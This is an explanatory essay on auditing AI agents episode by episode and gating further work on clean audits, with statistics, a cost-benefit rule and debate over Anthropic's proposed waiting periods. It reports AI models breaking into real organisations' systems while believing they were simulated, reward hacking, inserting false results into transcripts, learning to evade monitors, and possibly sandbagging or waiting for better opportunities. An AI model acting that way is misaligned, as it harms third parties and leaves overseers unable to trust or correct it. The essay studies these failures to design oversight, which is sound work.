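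Control evaluations generally find that monitoring catches many but not all deliberate attempts at misconduct, and that it does worse against models that are more capable or know more about the oversight.

This kind of evidence suits the audit scheme because it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. If the attacking team is at least as good at hiding misconduct as the agent, the measured hit rate is a cautious estimate of the real one. But a covertly misaligned model might deliberately do poorly when asked to attack, so that its developers underestimate it. The attacking team may also miss a tactic that an agent discovers during a long run.

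A test with many bad episodes can make an auditor's alarms look more reliable than they would be where bad episodes are rare. If half of 2,000 test episodes are bad, an auditor with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of the alarms are correct. If only one episode in 10,000 is bad, fewer than 1% of the same auditor's alarms are correct. Auditors who know that half the episodes are bad will also read more suspiciously than people who have seen nothing wrong for months. Researchers therefore need to report the miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, and to test auditors under conditions close to the real job.

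The gate adds something that a test of single episodes leaves out, because the first correct alarm stops the agent. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in every episode and that the auditor's chance of catching it is h each time, independently of earlier episodes. The expected number of bad episodes that get through before the first alarm is

(1 − h)/h.

If each audit has the same independent chance of catching misconduct, an auditor with a hit rate of 95% misses an average of about 0.05 bad episodes before catching an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, or one episode for every 19 agents. The average rises to 0.67 with a hit rate of 60% and to 9 with a hit rate of 10%. Even a poor auditor will therefore eventually stop an agent that keeps misbehaving, but not one that needs only a single episode to do irreversible harm.

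The formula's main weakness is its assumption that audits are independent. If an agent's argument that its surroundings are simulated works on a monitor once, it will probably work again in the next episode, so the agent could pass many more audits than the formula predicts. Researchers could measure this by running one attacking model through a long series of audited episodes and counting how many it completes before the first alarm.

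## What a clean audit permits next

After a clean audit, the operators decide whether to release the held effects of the finished episode and whether to let the agent start another. The audit is direct evidence about the held effects because the auditor has examined them. Past audits are evidence about the next episode only if the agent will face similar work with similar permissions.

### The decision rule

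Let B be the expected benefit of the next episode after the costs of running and auditing it, q the chance that it will include misconduct that nobody stops in time, and H the harm that would follow. The gate should open if

B > q · H.

Misconduct that the auditor catches only after an irreversible effect counts towards q, so a good auditor doesn't guarantee a low q.

Suppose the web-service company can give its agent either narrow permissions, which let it edit configuration files and restart programs, or wide ones, which also let it read the customer table and connect to any outside address. The company estimates q at 0.1% in both cases.

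| | Narrow permissions | Wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the next episode (B) | $200 | $300 |
| Harm from misconduct (H) | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected harm (q · H) | $5 | $2,000 |
| Highest acceptable q | 4% | 0.015% |

The company should let the AI continue with narrow permissions even if the true chance is 30 times the company's estimate. It should not let the AI continue with wide permissions, because they would add $1,995 of expected harm for $100 of benefit.

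H has to include harm to everyone. Suppose customers would bear most of the $2 million and the company expects to lose only $50,000. If the company counts only its own loss, it will accept a q of up to 0.6%, which is 40 times the proper limit.

### What a run of clean audits shows

Nobody can observe q directly, but a run of clean audits limits how high it can plausibly be. Suppose that each episode has the same independent chance p of containing misconduct, and that the auditor never misses any. The chance of n clean audits in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

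p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean episodes, the operators can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. If it were higher, at least one audit would probably have failed. They can't tell from the clean record whether the true rate is zero or, say, 0.9%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley, warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because no patient has yet been harmed. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, the upper limit for an agent with only ten clean episodes is about 26%, even if nobody has reason to think that it misbehaves that often.

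The web-service company would need 75 clean episodes to show that the rate is below the 4% limit for narrow permissions. If each episode takes one hour and each audit takes two, that would take less than ten days. The 0.015% limit for wide permissions would require 20,000 clean episodes, which would take one agent nearly seven years.

The second target is more realistic if the operators hold every outgoing connection until the audit is over. If the auditor catches 95% of misconduct, only a twentieth of it gets through. The acceptable rate of misconduct then rises to 0.3%, and about 1,000 clean episodes are enough. That is still four months of work, and holding connections helps only with tasks that can wait for them.

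### When the count no longer applies

If the auditor's hit rate is h, the limit becomes 3/(h · n). At a hit rate of 60%, 300 clean audits are consistent with a misconduct rate of up to 1.7%. When a report says a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients they watched, and for how long. An auditor's overall hit rate can also hide a kind of misconduct that the auditor never recognises. For that kind, h is zero, and no number of clean audits limits how often it could occur.

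When an agent gets a new permission, its count of clean episodes restarts at zero for the actions that permission makes possible. An agent that completed 300 episodes without access to the customer table had no opportunity to copy it, so its record is no evidence that it would leave the table alone if given access.

A new model also needs a new record. Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, but nobody could have known that from Mythos 5's record. Even an unchanged model can meet an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misconduct as severe as that in its four incidents. It had never tested with a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted area.

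The rule of three is weakest against a model that waits for a better opportunity. Suppose the operators think there is a 5% chance that their agent would behave well only until it gained access worth abusing. Both an honest agent and a waiting one would pass every audit before gaining that access, so after 300 clean audits the chance is still 5%. With wide permissions, that possibility alone adds $100,000 of expected harm. The 5% is an illustration, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents. Operators can make waiting less worthwhile by widening permissions in small steps. They can also plant false opportunities and see whether the agent takes them, though a capable model may recognise the test.

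### One ending among many

A model's output is partly random, so a log records only one way the episode could have gone. Anthropic demonstrated this with the internal research model from its July incidents. The model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the real internet, decided that it was in a replica, and broke into unrelated organisations' systems. At action 1,238, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

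An auditor who read only this log might conclude that the model stops once it realises that its target is real. Anthropic ran it again many times from the point of recognition, for up to ten actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. Anthropic then varied the conditions:

| Change before the rerun | Share of reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details altered to look fictitious | 0% |
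| Model's reasoning begun for it with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begun with a claim that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begun with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |

The model responded to evidence that it was attacking a real company, but it reliably stopped only when Anthropic wrote the conclusion into its reasoning.

The reruns don't show what would have happened over a longer period. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, half of all runs would end within about 120 actions and 95% within about 530. If its reasons for continuing stayed the same from one stretch to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic was unsure which was more likely.

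Auditors could apply this method to clean episodes. Suppose the web-service agent opened the customer table at call 60 and closed it without copying anything. A hundred reruns from that point, each ten calls long, would cost about $100, five times as much as the episode. If none contained misconduct, the rule of three would limit the chance of misconduct at that moment to about 3%. But reruns don't perfectly reproduce the original conditions. In Anthropic's longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the results of the tool calls. The model being tested could also still see its own earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged it to continue.

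A related experiment supports short episodes. Anthropic repeated the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". In a new episode, the instructions are again the last thing the agent has read, and its recent activity is no longer in its context.

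Handover notes may bring back some of the momentum. The software running Mythos 5 twice compacted its context, replacing the long history with a shorter version. When asked whether it might be affecting real systems, the model almost never admitted this after the first compaction, but did about 40% of the time after the second. Restarting from a summary can therefore preserve a false belief or weaken it.

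### After a failed audit

Operators can roll back the agent's changes, fix whatever led to the misconduct, retrain the model, or stop using it for that work. They will often need to do more than one of these. Restoring the customer table from a backup, for example, doesn't make the agent less likely to damage it again.

A developer can also roll back the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding more and more disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments to keep it from learning them again.

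Some repairs are simple, such as giving the model a way to quit. Anthropic reran its internal research model with a command for ending any task that had become impossible and a promise that using it would bring no penalty. The model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the reruns started from a later point in the episode, where the model was working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

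Retraining on audit findings is riskier because it can teach concealment. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model on three tasks with loopholes and penalised it whenever a monitor detected cheating. On the coding task, the model still learned to cheat in most runs, in ways the monitor missed. The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would keep detecting cheating during training.

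Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that knew the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random, 10% or 30% of the time. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. A real auditor tends to repeat its mistakes, which gives a model a pattern to learn that random errors lack. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more cheating but were also more likely to teach evasion. On the other two tasks, some better-designed monitors brought cheating back down to the level before training. The model had only 4 billion parameters and wrote no reasoning text, so larger agents may behave differently.

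Developers already treat reasoning text as a special case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company put no direct training pressure on the two models' reasoning, to avoid teaching them to hide it. Developers can also apply such pressure by accident, as Google once did. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its own runs to train on reasoning text.

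Repairing the task is a safer use of an audit finding. If the agent cheated because the task was impossible, making it possible removes the motive to cheat and gives the agent nothing to hide. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training reduced cheating with and without a monitor.

Rejecting every model that fails an audit also favours models that conceal misbehaviour, but much more weakly than training against the auditor, which could create new ones. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 80 behave well, 15 misbehave openly and 5 misbehave but fool the auditor. Rejecting the 15 raises the share of concealers from 5% to 5.9%.

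The audit record also needs adjusting after a failure. If one episode in 300 fails and the operators change nothing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If they retrain the model, the earlier episodes are no longer evidence about it, so the count starts again.

A decision to stop needs a condition for starting again. Without one, work is likely to resume because of commercial pressure. During a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic paused most new features and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its earlier work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

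### Low and high stakes

How much a clean record should count depends on whether anyone can correct the next mistake. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a long period. When the system makes mistakes, they collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do lasting harm before retraining takes effect.

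In Christiano's formal version, a system makes T decisions. The most that any one of them can change the outcome is ρ, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of a mistake. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to at most a constant times

ρ · k · √T.

Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions should cause only ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision falls as the system learns. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them too.

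The quantity ρ · k is the damage that can build up before a correction. In the audit scheme, k is roughly the number of actions in an episode. If one call with narrow permissions can do at most $25 of damage, an episode of 200 calls can do at most $5,000, which the company can survive and learn from. With wide permissions, a single call could leak the customer table and cost $2 million, and shortening the episode to 100 calls would not help. Holding the outgoing connection until after the audit would help, because the auditor would have a chance to catch the leak before it happened.

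The stakes are low only if the agent also can't interfere with the process that corrects it. The agents that put false results into OpenAI's transcripts came close to breaking this condition. A long series of small decisions can also end badly if people don't understand them. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of tiny steps. AI could still make that world steadily worse through steps that nobody recognises as harmful.

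### Gates on training environments and new models

AI companies have begun to set gates on units larger than an episode, such as training environments. During a month-long freeze on changes to its training environments in April 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and wrote a specification that every environment and reward now has to meet. It flagged more than 10% of its environments, and each of these needed repair and a new certificate before it could enter another training run. As with the gate in the audit scheme, somebody had to give approval first. The review was only as reliable as the reviewers, some of whom dismissed correct flags.

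In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a legal waiting period for whole models. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

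Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

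The length of the pretraining delay depends on results, since Amodei said it would continue if safety and security progress was still unsatisfactory in January. A waiting period, by contrast, ends on a fixed date unless someone extends it, regardless of what people have found. A 14-day wait starting with Anthropic's July search of old transcripts would have ended weeks before the company corrected its diagnosis in September.

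Fourteen days is long enough for many audits but not for a slow investigation. At three hours a round, one agent could complete 112 audited episodes in that time, and a hundred agents on separate jobs could complete 11,200. If all 11,200 episodes were clean and the auditors missed nothing, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.03%, but only for the kind of work the agents had done.

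Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time such gates would buy:

| Gate | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

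The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

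### The commercial case against delay

Operators should count the cost of waiting for an audit. If the broken website loses $500 an hour, a two-hour audit before the repair goes live costs $1,000. With narrow permissions, holding the repair avoids at most $5 of expected harm, so the company should release it at once and audit it afterwards. With wide permissions, holding the agent's outgoing connections avoids about $1,900 of expected harm if the auditor catches 95% of misconduct, so waiting is worth the $1,000.

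For an AI developer, the larger drawback of a delay is losing ground to competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times links Anthropic's choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors, who want new models released quickly. Anthropic's shares, listed earlier that month, had dipped below their initial price, but they rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punished the decision.

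Companies also have a safety argument for staying ahead. Amodei believes that a leading company can do more to move its rivals towards better practices, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leader also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that a company in second place can still set an example.

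If the law imposed the same wait on every company, none would fall behind the others by waiting, but rivals abroad would still be free to continue. Amodei and Mowshowitz think the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and has other means of slowing China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement.

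David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, opposes requiring developers to seek approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability should discipline them instead, and that they are free to slow down on their own. Liability would bring a company's private estimate of H closer to the true value. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

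Some supporters of slower AI development want a smaller slowdown than their opponents suggest. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a signatory of an open letter on slowing development who has in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also expects progress to keep feeling fast, and wants the extra time for work on preventing risks to catch up.
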